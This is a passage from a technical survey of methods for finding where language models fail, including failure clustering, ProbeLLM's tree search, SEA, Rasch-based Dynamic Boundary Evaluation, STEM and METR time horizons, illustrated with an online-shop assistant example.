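If the clusters capture real weaknesses, a few tasks from each should be enough to show where a new model is weak. Saban tested this by holding out one model at a time, building FailureScope's clusters from the other 17, and treating the held-out model as new. Including the held-out model's results would have made the test too easy, because the tasks it fails would already have been grouped together.

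The held-out model's failure rates on a small sample of tasks give a ranking of the clusters from weakest to strongest. Saban compared this with the ranking from its full results using Kendall's tau, which counts how many pairs of clusters are in the same order in both rankings. Without ties, the formula is

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2),

where n is the number of clusters, C is the number of pairs in the same order and D is the number in opposite orders. Tau ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Five clusters make ten pairs, so if nine agree and one doesn't, tau is 0.8.

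To choose tasks by cluster, FailureScope takes at least three from each cluster and spreads the rest in proportion to cluster size. Saban compared this with several alternatives, including drawing from every benchmark, choosing the tasks with the least certain outcomes, and item response theory, a statistical method that estimates task difficulty and model ability together. The average values of tau were:

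| How the tasks were chosen | 25 tasks | 50 tasks | 100 tasks | 250 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By cluster | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| From every benchmark | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Least certain outcome | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Item response theory | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| At random | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

With 50 tasks, choosing by cluster puts about 90% of pairs in the right order, compared with 67% for random choice. Its lead over drawing tasks from every benchmark is less certain, because the margins of error overlap (0.81 ± 0.13 and 0.64 ± 0.09). That lead is gone by 100 tasks, and at 500 three of the alternatives do better. A team that can run 100 tasks therefore has little reason to build the clusters, which requires first running every task on every model. The method might still be worthwhile when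 each task is expensive, such as a long job for an agent.

It is also unclear how many weaknesses the 0.81 covers. The stated minimum of three tasks per cluster would require 75 tasks for 25 clusters, so a sample of 50 is too small. It would be enough for 15 clusters, but the ranking would then describe the model more coarsely. And a high tau doesn't rule out marking errors, since the same errors affect both rankings.

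### Predicting failures from a similar model

Saban also tried to predict the clusters in which a held-out model would fail more than half of the tasks. The measure was AUC, the chance that one of these clusters gets a higher predicted failure rate than one of the others. Guessing gives 0.5. Following the majority of the other models scored 0.74, and using the five most similar models (the k-nearest-neighbour method) scored 0.84. Copying the single most similar model did best, with 0.88.

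This suggests that a close relative is more useful than a general pattern across models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more of their errors when they have the same developer or base architecture. Saban's 18 models include several such relatives, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and three sizes of Llama-2, so a held-out model often still has a relative in the set. With the five-model method, the AUC was 1.00 for GPT-4o-mini but 0.51 for Yi-34B, which had no relative in the set. Saban attributes the low scores to missing results for the open models, which may well be part of the reason.

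Copying the old version's results to predict where a new version of a deployed model will fail can't reveal a regression, because it assumes that both versions fail on the same tasks. Saban tested only models within the same range of ability, and cautions that clusters built from weaker models may not suit a much stronger one.

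## ProbeLLM: searching for failures that no benchmark contains

ProbeLLM writes new test questions while it tests a model, and uses the results so far to decide what to ask next. EvalTree and FailureScope can only find weaknesses that show up in an existing benchmark, but *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used benchmarks only as a starting point. The program asked each model benchmark questions until the model had failed a few, then used 100 new questions to explore from those failures.

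### Choosing the next question

ProbeLLM bases each new question on an earlier one, so the questions form trees. It keeps a separate tree for each of its two ways of writing questions.

Macro mode looks for new topics. The program groups the questions asked so far by their embeddings, picks a typical one from each group, and tells a language model (the generator) to write a question on a topic that none of them covers. In an example from *Core Concepts*, part of ProbeLLM's documentation, a model that has failed questions on motion, heat and optics gets one on quantum entanglement.

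Micro mode stays on the same topic and changes the wording or a detail. "What is the capital of France?" might become "Name the capital city of France" or a multiple-choice question. If the model fails several variations, the first failure was probably not a fluke.

To divide the budget, ProbeLLM uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method developed for game-playing programs. It first chooses a mode, then works its way down that mode's tree, taking the branch with the highest score at each step:

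score = E/N + β√(ln P / N)

N is the number of questions tried in the branch, E is the number the model failed, and P is the number tried in all the branches at that point. E/N is the observed failure rate. The rest is a bonus that shrinks as the branch gets more questions, and β sets its size. The default β is √2, according to *MCTS Search Engine*, ProbeLLM's documentation for the search code.

Suppose ProbeLLM has asked the online shop's support assistant 50 questions. Forty were about currency refunds, and the assistant failed 20. Ten were about late deliveries, and it failed 3. The scores are:

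- Currency refunds: 20/40 + 1.414 × √(ln 50 / 40) = 0.50 + 0.44 = 0.94
- Late deliveries: 3/10 + 1.414 × √(ln 50 / 10) = 0.30 + 0.88 = 1.18

The next question is therefore about late deliveries, even though the assistant has failed fewer questions on that topic, because ten questions are too few to rule it out. If the assistant keeps failing 30% of them, the bonus shrinks and the search returns to currency refunds after ten more questions.

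With this weight, the search spreads its questions quite widely. If the model failed 70% of the questions in one branch and 50% in another, the first branch would get only about 70 of the 100 questions.

Huang and colleagues also give a proof that the search eventually settles on the most productive branch, but it offers no assurance for a budget of 100 questions. The proof limits the number of questions spent on a worse branch to about 8 ln n / Δ² + 4, where n is the total number of questions and Δ is the difference in failure rates. For 100 questions and a difference of 20 percentage points, the limit is about 925, more than nine times the budget.

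### Wrong reference answers and false failures

A new question has no stored answer, so ProbeLLM has to produce one. The generator searches the web for facts or runs Python code for calculations, then writes a short reference answer from the result. If the code crashes, the generator receives the error message and can try again up to three times. If it still fails, ProbeLLM discards the question and doesn't count it toward the budget. A judge, GPT-5.2 in these experiments, then compares the tested model's answer with the reference, strictly on facts but allowing for differences in wording.

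If the reference answer is wrong, a correct reply counts as a failure. Say the shop refunds customers at the exchange rate on the day of purchase, but the generator's code uses today's rate. The assistant correctly answers €25.00, the reference answer is €24.10, and the judge marks the assistant wrong. This false failure raises the branch's failure rate, so ProbeLLM writes more questions like it. If the code repeats the error in those questions, the assistant appears to have a consistent weakness.

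Five people checked a sample of questions. They agreed with every judge's verdict they reviewed and confirmed 93.6% of the reference answers. The remaining 6.4% matters most for strong models, which have fewer real failures. GPT-5.2 failed 29% of its questions in one experiment. If 6.4% of the reference answers were wrong and GPT-5.2 had answered all those questions correctly, 22% of its apparent failures would be false. For Llama 3.1 8B, which failed 80%, the figure would be at most 8%.

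The measured failure rate depends heavily on which model writes the questions. GPT-5.2 failed 32% of the questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 46% of those written by Llama 3.3 70B, a much weaker model. On programming questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 20% of Claude's and 71% of Llama's. Huang and colleagues take the higher rates as a sign that Llama exposed more severe weaknesses. Wrong reference answers seem at least as likely an explanation, since a weaker model probably makes more mistakes when writing them. Checking a sample of Llama's reference answers by hand would show which explanation is right.

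### From failures to failure modes

Huang and colleagues use "failure mode" to mean a group of failures with the same underlying mistake, which is narrower than a failure cluster. To find these groups, GPT-5.2 compares each wrong answer with the reference and describes the error. The program embeds this description together with the question, so two refund questions can end up far apart if the assistant got them wrong in different ways. HDBSCAN, the algorithm FailureScope also uses, then groups the failures.

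A language model writes a description of each group of failures. Its input includes a few failures from the centre of the group, which show the typical mistake, and some from the edge, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model got right.

In an invented example, a customer buys two items for ¥6,000 and ¥4,000 with a 10% discount code, then returns the cheaper one. At ¥160 to the euro, the correct refund is ¥3,600, or €22.50, but the assistant answers €25.00. The most similar success is the same order without the discount code, for which the assistant correctly answers €25.00.

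A language model that sees only the failure might well describe it as "makes mistakes in currency refunds". The success shows that the assistant can convert yen and handle a partial return. The assistant gets the discount wrong, so a better description is "refunds the full price of an item bought with a discount code". A developer could then test discount codes on refunds in euros, where the assistant may make the same mistake.

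A pair is this informative only if the two questions are close, and the most similar success may not be close to the failure. Llama 3.1 8B failed 90 of 100 questions in the search that started from MBPP, the Python benchmark, which left only ten successes to pair with the failures. Chance can also produce a misleading pair, because ProbeLLM asks each question once. If the assistant had a 50% chance of passing each question, it would pass exactly one of them half the time, even though the discount code made no difference.

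Some of the resulting descriptions are much more specific than EvalTree's. In one group, the tested model designed a library database with a separate table for authors, but also kept each author's name in the table of books. Anyone correcting a name would have to change it in both places. This is a real mistake, but a database can be designed well in many ways, so comparing a response with a single reference answer is a poor way to mark it.

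The human annotators found the groups coherent. Shown four failures from one group and one from another, they picked the odd one out 93.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They rated the descriptions 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness.

The groups depend on HDBSCAN's settings. Huang and colleagues tried a range of settings on four models and looked at pairs of failures that shared a group under at least one setting. On average, these pairs stayed together under 55% to 82% of the settings, depending on the model. They call this robust, but at 55% many of the groups must change considerably from one setting to another.

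### Results on twelve models

The main experiment tested 12 models, starting from five benchmarks: MMLU, MBPP, SuperGLUE (language understanding), HellaSwag (choosing what plausibly happens next) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Average error rates ranged from 37% for GPT-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to 80% for Llama 3.1 8B. The 500 questions for each model cost less than $50, or less than $0.10 per question.

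Huang and colleagues compared ProbeLLM with two earlier methods on Llama 3.1 8B. AutoDetect groups a model's failures into topics and writes harder questions on each topic. PAIR repeatedly rewrites a prompt in response to the model's answers, and its designers built it to get round safety training. The error rates were:

| Starting benchmark | AutoDetect | PAIR | ProbeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 45% | 35% | 75% |
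| MBPP | 46% | 38% | 90% |
| MMLU | 67% | 46% | 86% |
| SuperGLUE | 38% | 44% | 71% |
| TruthfulQA | 56% | 40% | 78% |

This is a large lead, but it was measured on one small model. ProbeLLM also had an advantage because it started from questions Llama had already failed, while the other two started from ordinary benchmark questions. Huang and colleagues describe PAIR as a reference point rather than a strict competitor because it has a different purpose.

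The failures ProbeLLM found were also easier to group. HDBSCAN left 37% of them ungrouped, compared with 61% for AutoDetect and 77% for PAIR. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, 50.5% of the failures ProbeLLM found belonged to no failure mode.

The searches also produced more clusters than the benchmarks did. For DeepSeek-V3.2, 121 failures from existing benchmarks fell into 4 clusters, while 108 from ProbeLLM fell into 10. Some of this increase may come from Micro mode. If a model fails ten variations of one question, HDBSCAN can easily make a cluster of them. A model could therefore have many clusters because ProbeLLM varied many questions, even if a few basic mistakes caused all the failures.

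Across the 12 models, the number of clusters rose with the average error rate, with a correlation of 0.864. Huang and colleagues conclude that models with higher error rates fail in more varied ways. But every model answered the same number of questions, so HDBSCAN had more failures to group for models with higher error rates. GPT-oss-20b had about 185 failures and Llama 3.1 8B about 400. More failures usually mean more clusters, even if the failures are no more varied. Clustering 180 failures from each model would have been a fairer comparison.

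Other results suggest that the number of clusters isn't a dependable measure of variety. GPT-5.2 had 5 clusters in the run where it failed 29% of questions, but 10 in the run with Claude's questions, where it failed 32%. A Mistral 7B model from 2023 failed 81% of questions and a model of similar size from December 2025 failed 57%, but both had 16 clusters.

Training on the failures helped models answer similar questions. The gains grew until the training set reached 150 to 200 examples and then levelled off, while scores on the ordinary benchmarks stayed about the same.

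### How much the search contributes

Huang and colleagues found that letting the tree grow deeper raised the error rate on four of the five starting benchmarks. Questions written with web search or code exposed more failures than questions that were simply reworded. The share of questions written in Macro mode ranged from 27% to 82% in the main experiment and had no clear relationship with the error rate.

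ProbeLLM includes no experiment that switches off either mode or replaces the selection formula with random choice. We therefore can't tell from its results how much of the high error rate comes from the search, and how much comes from starting with failed questions and having a strong model write difficult new ones.

Evidence from other projects suggests that adaptive search helps. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026), adaptive methods with a budget of 50 tests achieved 66% to 86% of the best possible result, compared with about 24% for random choice. The advantage largely disappears when the budget is big enough to run nearly every available test. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) looked for errors in meeting assistants with 200 questions at a time. Replacing the search with a fixed bank of questions lowered its main measure, originally 7.1%, by 2.6 percentage points. Removing the component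 that planned what kind of thinking each question should require lowered it by 4.2 points, so writing the right kinds of question may matter more than reacting to the answers.

### SEA: searching an encyclopedia

Stochastic error ascent (SEA) searches a fixed collection of documents for facts that a language model gets wrong. In *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, Song, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran it on 28.8 million Wikipedia paragraphs.

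SEA starts with 40 paragraphs from 13 subject areas. GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions about each one and rewords them, so that an error caused by one phrasing doesn't count as a gap in knowledge. Whenever the tested model gets more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong, SEA finds the 50 most similar paragraphs. It draws the next 40 at random from all the paragraphs it has found this way, and repeats the process until the budget runs out. It stops searching from a paragraph if the paragraphs found through it have an average error rate below 50%.

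Across eight models, the average error rate was 38%, compared with 30% for AutoBencher, which builds difficult benchmarks from pages on a chosen topic. SEA was also much cheaper:

| Method | Cost per error found |
|---|---|
| SEA | $0.006 |
| AutoBencher | $0.054 |
| Automated Capability Discovery | $3.595 |

Automated Capability Discovery has a language model invent tasks from its own knowledge. SEA appears about 600 times cheaper than this method, but the comparison counts failed tasks for one and failed paragraphs for the other. SEA's ninefold saving over AutoBencher is more meaningful.

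Unlike Huang and colleagues, Song and colleagues tested SEA with random selection. When SEA chose paragraphs at random instead of by similarity to earlier failures, the error rate barely rose during the search. The rise seen with SEA's usual selection therefore came from choosing similar paragraphs.

SEA's reference answers are easier to check because each comes from a known Wikipedia paragraph. Five students compared 1,000 answers with their source paragraphs and found no mistakes. That check can't catch an error in Wikipedia, or a question that can't be understood without its paragraph, such as "Who succeeded him as mayor?"

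At ProbeLLM's highest average price per question, finding one failure costs roughly $0.12 to $0.26, depending on the model's error rate. This is at least 20 times SEA's figure, although the two projects used different models to write the questions. SEA is probably the better choice for a team that only wants to find facts a model doesn't know, but it can't find the discount mistake in the refund example, because that mistake isn't about a fact in an encyclopedia.

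### Why users meet a different error rate

Both methods test a model more heavily where it has already failed, so their error rates don't estimate how often users get a wrong answer. Suppose refunds with discount codes make up 2% of the shop's requests, and the assistant fails 80% of them and 2% of everything else. Customers then get a wrong answer 3.6% of the time (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.02). If 70 of a search's 100 questions are about these refunds, its error rate will be about 57%.

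*Where World Models Break* (2026) makes the same distinction for models that predict how a scene will change. Within 64 tries, its search reached a preset level of failure in 54.7% of runs, compared with 10.9% for random search. The paper notes that the random-search figure doesn't estimate how often such failures occur in use.

A team needs a random sample of real requests to measure how often users encounter failures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes one way to estimate this before release. OpenAI took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. The same procedure's estimates for the previous model typically differed from the real rates by a factor of 1.2.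 The card also reports error rates on deliberately difficult prompts, but warns that these don't represent average traffic.

Factual errors show a similar gap. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2, with web browsing, had a factual error rate below 1% in five areas, including law and finance, on prompts representative of real conversations. The rate from ProbeLLM was 29%, although the questions and grading also differed. Error rates on real traffic can be higher. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 20.6% of GPT-4o's responses contained at least one major error, compared with 4.8% for GPT-5 with reasoning.

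Random samples can easily miss rare failures. At a rate of 8.6 violations per 100,000 replies, a sample of 10,000 has about a 42% chance of containing none. A search is better for discovering such failures, and the team can then use real traffic to measure how much they matter. In the shop's case, ProbeLLM might reveal the problem with discount codes. The team would then work out what share of logged requests involve a discount code (2%) and test the assistant on a random sample of those requests (80% failed). Multiplying the two rates shows that the mistake affects 1.6% of all requests, which is nearly half of the wrong answers customers receive.

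## Dynamic Boundary Evaluation: finding prompts a model passes half the time

Dynamic Boundary Evaluation (DBE) estimates a model's ability from prompts that it passes about half the time. ProbeLLM's search instead favours questions that the model fails, ideally every time. But a prompt that a model always fails or always passes shows only whether the model's limit lies below or above that prompt's difficulty.

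Whole benchmarks have the same problem when they are too easy or too hard. Wang and colleagues, who developed DBE, cite GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A Claude Opus model scored 91.3% on it and a Qwen Plus model scored 90.4%, but they differed by more than 20% on the harder SuperGPQA.

### The Rasch model

DBE uses item response theory, which comes from educational testing. Its simplest form is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item (a single test question or prompt) a difficulty β. The probability of a pass is

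p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β))).

When ability equals difficulty, p is 0.5. Ability and difficulty are both measured in logits, and each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by about 2.7.

One run of an item with pass probability p provides p(1 − p) units of information about ability. A small rise in ability raises the pass probability by p(1 − p) times that amount, so the signal is strongest at p = 0.5. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is also p(1 − p), so chance has the most influence at p = 0.5 too. Information is the squared signal divided by the variance, which equals p(1 − p).

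The standard error of the estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Suppose the online shop's support assistant has an ability of 1:

| Item | Difficulty | Pass probability | Information per run | Runs for a standard error of 0.2 logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −2 | 0.95 | 0.045 | about 550 |
| Matched | 1 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 100 |
| Hard | 4 | 0.05 | 0.045 | about 550 |

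A pass rate of one half is informative only if it reflects ability. A model that guesses at yes-or-no questions also passes half of them, however hard they are. The Rasch model does not account for guessing, because its pass probability falls towards zero as items get harder.

It also assumes that the gap in difficulty between two items is the same for every model. If a partial refund is one logit harder than a full refund for one model, it must be one logit harder for all of them. This assumption lets evaluators put models tested on different items on one scale.

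### Building the scale

Wang and colleagues built a separate scale for each of four categories: following instructions with constraints, resisting pressure to agree with a false claim (sycophancy resistance), answering harmless requests that look dangerous, and refusing harmful requests.

For instruction following, the researchers started with 823 plain writing tasks and 83 kinds of constraint. A program attaches up to three constraints to a task. For example, a short article might have to include the words "horizon" and "fountain" and be between 80 and 120 words long. Code then checks whether the answer meets every constraint. The researchers first wrote their own checks for 25 of the constraints. When they compared these with the original benchmark's code, they found three bugs, which could have made easy items look hard, so they switched to the original code.

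Each item's difficulty is based on the results of a fixed reference panel of models. The panel has nine open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and DeepSeek families, with between 4 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). For each category, the program generated 500 random items and ran each one up to 40 times on every panel model, for up to 180,000 runs per category.

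DBE keeps an item if at least one panel model passes it between 20% and 80% of the time. In instruction following, 183 of 500 items qualified. A rule based on the panel's average would keep some useless items. If eight models always pass an item and the ninth always fails it, the average is 89%, but the results show only that the item's difficulty lies between the ninth model's ability and the others'.

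To save computation, the program starts with 14 runs per model. If every panel model passes all 14 or fails all 14, the program drops the item without doing the remaining 26 runs. A model with a true pass rate of 20% has a 4.4% chance of failing all 14, so this step loses few useful items. The step saves an estimated third of the runs in instruction following, but only 3.5% in sycophancy resistance, where far more items are near some model's boundary.

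The program then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, with the panel's average ability set to zero. In instruction following, the models' abilities range from −1.25 to 0.96. On an item of difficulty 0, the weakest model would therefore pass 22% of the time and the strongest 72%.

### Choosing the next item

DBE tests a new model adaptively, choosing items based on the results so far, so the model doesn't have to take every item. The model starts with five items spread across the range of difficulty, which give a rough estimate of its ability. The program then picks the unused item that would give the most information about a model of that ability, runs it 40 times and updates the estimate.

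Suppose the estimate is 0.5 and the remaining items have difficulties of −1, 0.4 and 2. Their information per run is 0.149, 0.249 and 0.149, so the program picks the item with difficulty 0.4. It stops once the estimate has changed by less than 0.02 logits three times in a row, or after about 50 items. This takes at most about 2,000 runs, compared with 7,320 for all 183 instruction-following items.

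### Searching for new boundary items

Adaptive testing works poorly when a model is much stronger or weaker than the panel, because few items match its ability. If the model's estimated ability stays more than 0.5 logits outside the panel's range for two steps in a row, DBE searches for new items.

The search picks a plain request, decides how many difficulties to add (from none to three) and chooses which ones. For the support assistant, the request might be a refund, and the added difficulties might be a foreign currency, a partial return and a discount code. The program runs the result on the model and gives it a reward of

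r = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|,

where p is the observed pass rate. The reward is 1 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.6 at 30% or 70%, and 0 at 0% or 100%.

The program uses Thompson sampling on these rewards to decide what to try next. For each request and each added difficulty, it keeps a range of plausible values for the average reward. It draws one value at random from each range and picks the option with the highest. It therefore often picks options that have done well, but still sometimes tries those with few trials. The program becomes more likely to add another difficulty after an item that is too easy, and to add fewer after one that is too hard.

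The search normally aims for 50 boundary items. In instruction following, an item counts if its observed pass rate is between 45% and 55%, or 18 to 22 passes in 40 runs. Some items further from the boundary qualify by chance. An item with a true pass rate of 60% would fall in that range about 30% of the time, compared with 57% for an item with a true rate of 50%. A team may want to reuse the items, for example because results near one half are the most likely to change between model versions, but it should run them again first.

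The new items don't have a position on the scale yet. The tested model passes them half the time, but that could happen with hard items and a strong model or with easy items and a weak one. The panel therefore runs them too, which takes another 18,000 runs for 50 items.

### How stable and accurate the scale is

Wang and colleagues tested how much the scale depends on the choice of panel by leaving out one model at a time. The items stayed in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.978. The median change in difficulty was 0.08 to 0.12 logits, depending on the category. A change of that size moves a predicted 50% pass rate by 2 or 3 percentage points. A few items moved by more than 10 logits, enough to move a predicted 50% pass rate to nearly 0% or 100%.

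Ability estimates were steadier because errors in many items partly cancel out. When one model was left out and the difficulties were estimated from the other eight, its estimated ability changed by at most 0.082 logits. That is a change of about 2 percentage points in its pass rate on an item it passes about half the time.

Leaving out one model at a time still changed the difficulty estimates more than the Rasch model predicts. The researchers repeated the procedure on simulated results that fit the Rasch model exactly. The median change in difficulty was 2.5 to 3.6 times as large in the real results as in the simulations. Which items are hard seems to differ across the panel models by more than chance would explain.

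To test the search, Wang and colleagues ran it on each panel model and used the whole panel to measure the difficulty of the items it found. The search found harder items for stronger models, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97 across the four categories. This check is partly circular, since each model's pass rate of about 50% on its own items helps determine their measured difficulty. With difficulty measured using only the other eight models, the correlations were still 0.82 to 0.97.

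Predictions for single items were much less accurate. In instruction following, the typical error in a boundary item's predicted pass rate was between 16 and 29 percentage points, depending on the model. Chance variation over 40 runs accounts for only about 8 points. The scale is therefore reasonable for ranking models, but a developer who needs a particular prompt's pass rate should run that prompt.

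### Results on five unseen models

The researchers also tested five models from families outside the panel. For each, they compared the ability estimated by the short adaptive test with the one estimated from all the items. These were the results for instruction following, with the pass rate each estimate implies on an item of difficulty 0:

| Model | Ability, short test | Ability, all items | Pass rate, short test | Pass rate, all items |
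|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | −0.10 | 0.18 | 48% | 54% |
| granite-4.1-8b | 0.06 | 0.56 | 51% | 64% |
| phi-4 | −0.88 | −0.83 | 29% | 30% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 0.50 | 0.37 | 62% | 59% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 1.28 | 1.38 | 78% | 80% |

The short test ranks Phi-4-reasoning-plus above granite, while the full set of items ranks it below. For models within the panel's range, the average gap between the two ability estimates was 0.13 to 0.24 logits, depending on the category. On an item with a 50% pass rate, this is 3 to 6 percentage points. Outside the range, the average gap was as high as 0.74 logits, or 18 points. These gaps measure how well the short test reproduces the full set's estimates. They can't reveal errors that both share, because the models' true abilities are unknown.

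Granite's gap of 0.50 logits is too large to be the result of too few runs. If the Rasch model held, even ten well-matched items, each run 40 times, would give a standard error of only 0.1 logits. The items in the short test probably required a somewhat different mix of abilities from those in the full set.

Wang and colleagues added new boundary items in six cases where a model was outside the panel's range. The gap between the short and long estimates narrowed in most of these cases, and the average gap fell from 0.68 to 0.31 logits. For Falcon in instruction following, however, the gap grew from 0.10 to 0.23, and the long estimate rose from 1.38 to 1.76.

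The rule for starting the search is also weak because it relies on the short test. For sycophancy resistance, that test estimated Phi-4-reasoning-plus's ability at 1.78, well within the panel's range, while the full set of items gave 3.13. With an estimate of 1.78, DBE would not search for new items.

### One scale per category

Using a single scale for each category assumes that its items have the same order of difficulty for all models. Suppose one model keeps to word limits but omits required keywords, and another does the reverse. A word-limit item is then easier than a keyword item for the first model and harder for the second, so no single pair of difficulties fits both. An ability score would average over the two weaknesses, whereas EvalTree could list them separately.

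Wang and colleagues compared the Rasch model with four more flexible statistical models. Some let the pass rate rise more steeply with ability on certain items or allowed for guessing, and others gave each language model two or three separate abilities. They hid a tenth of the results and used each statistical model to predict them. The Rasch model predicted best in three of the four categories, including instruction following. A version that allowed for guessing predicted best in harmful-request refusal.

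This is a good practical reason to use the Rasch model, but weak evidence that each category involves only one ability. The versions with several abilities fitted the visible results best in every category, even after a standard penalty for their extra parameters. They probably predicted the hidden results badly because nine panel models provide too little data to estimate those parameters. The Rasch model's predictions were also inaccurate, with a typical error of 26 percentage points on the hidden instruction-following results.

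### A panel of small models

The panel models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, which makes the scale hard to extend upwards. Suppose a new model is four logits above the strongest panel model in instruction following. On an item that the new model passes half the time, the nine panel models together would pass only about 3 of their 360 runs on average. A single extra or missing pass would noticeably change the item's estimated difficulty.

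The search might not find prompts hard enough for a strong model, because it adds at most three constraints to a request and a strong model may meet almost any three. To test a current model, a team would need harder constraints and a stronger panel, and would have to rebuild the scale from scratch. The five unseen models had at most 14 billion parameters, so their results don't show how DBE would perform on a frontier model.

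### Grading by language models

Code grades the instruction-following items. In the other three categories, a language model writes the prompts and an LLM judge grades the answers. Forty runs reduce the effect of random grading errors, but they can't remove a consistent bias. Suppose a model corrects a user's false claim every time, but politely in half its answers, and the judge marks the polite corrections as agreement. The observed pass rate would be 50%, and DBE would save the prompt as a boundary item even though the true pass rate is 100%.

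Answers cut off by a length limit could cause a similar error. The researchers checked this for all 36 combinations of panel model and category. In 35 of them, cut-off answers could have changed the average pass rate by less than 4 percentage points. The exception involved a Qwen model that sometimes got stuck producing strings of accent marks.

### STEM: comparing models of different sizes

In *STEM*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) define the boundary without repeated runs, using questions that small models in a family get wrong and larger ones get right. They tested eight Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, on six benchmarks and recorded one result per model for each question. If the three smallest models fail a question and the other five pass, the question marks the step from the third-smallest model to the fourth.

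STEM tests a new model on an equal number of questions from each step and looks for the point where its accuracy drops sharply. This places the model between two Qwen models. A question at that step is not necessarily a boundary sample in DBE's sense, because the new model might always pass it or always fail it.

Many questions don't show a single clean step. Between 13% of questions on GSM8K and 66% on GPQA had irregular patterns, such as a small model passing and a larger one failing. Hu and colleagues discard these questions and take the irregularities as a sign that smaller models had memorised the answers.

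Chance could produce many of the same patterns. Suppose three neighbouring models have pass probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, while all smaller models always fail and all larger ones always pass. Running each model once would give an irregular pattern 30% of the time. Guessing makes irregular patterns more common. If all eight models guessed on GPQA's four-option questions, 85% of the patterns would be irregular.

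Hu and colleagues tested STEM on only two models outside the Qwen family, Llama 3 8B and GLM4-9B. They repeated the test 100 times with different samples of questions, and STEM placed both models between the correct pair of Qwen models every time. Random samples of the same size also placed Llama correctly every time but GLM only 88% of the time, so the evidence that STEM does better than random sampling comes from GLM alone.

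### Knowledge boundaries

For factual questions, the boundary can depend on the question's wording. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, count a fact as inside a model's knowledge boundary if at least one wording gets the right answer. They divide facts into those the model gives under every wording, only some wordings, or none.

Nobody can try every wording of a question, so a program searches for a good one. It represents the question as numbers, adjusts them to make the correct answer more likely, with a penalty to discourage changes of meaning, and converts them back into words. The method requires access to the model's internal calculations, so a company that reaches a model only through an online service can't use it.

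On KAssess, a set of factual questions, Llama 2 7B answered 24% correctly with one randomly chosen wording, 50% with the best of the benchmark's own wordings, and 70% with wordings found by the search. To check that the search wasn't just leading the model to the expected answers, the researchers also tried it on false facts. On one set of these, Llama 2 produced the false answer 3.4% of the time with the searched wordings, compared with 1.3% with a single wording.

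The 70% is an estimate of what the model can produce with the right prompt. A customer who asks once, in their own words, will probably get results closer to the 24%. If the gap is large, better prompts may fix many failures without new training. The experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters, and newer models may be less sensitive to wording.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, use the model's uncertainty instead of its accuracy to locate the boundary. They measure entropy, which is low when the model gives nearly all the probability to one next word and high when it spreads the probability over many. They count a question with low entropy as inside the boundary. Another language model writes the questions and earns a reward whenever the entropy changes sharply from one question to the next, which Wang and Lu expect to happen near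 the boundary.

Entropy separated answerable from unanswerable questions better overall than seven other measures on three existing datasets, but its average scores were only 67% to 70%. A model can be confidently wrong or unsure how to phrase an answer it knows. Answer length may also distort the measure. Wang and Lu use thresholds of 40 and 170, far above the maximum entropy of a single word choice, so they presumably add up the entropy over the whole answer. A long correct answer could then look more uncertain than a short wrong one.

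### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which its predicted success rate is one half. METR updated its estimates in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing an account in The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The update added much longer tasks; with the earlier set, METR considered estimates above 16 hours unreliable. Most tasks in the earlier set involved software, and success on them doesn't necessarily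 carry over to work that requires judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Tasks near the horizon aren't all boundary samples, either. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

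## ADeLe: predicting success on unfamiliar tasks

ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") rates how demanding a task is on 18 scales, then uses the ratings to predict whether a particular model will pass it. Dynamic Boundary Evaluation measures a model's ability within one category of task, such as following instructions, and gives no pass rate for tasks outside it. Customers send requests outside the categories a team has tested, so the team needs a way to predict whether the model can handle them.

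### Three kinds of unfamiliar request

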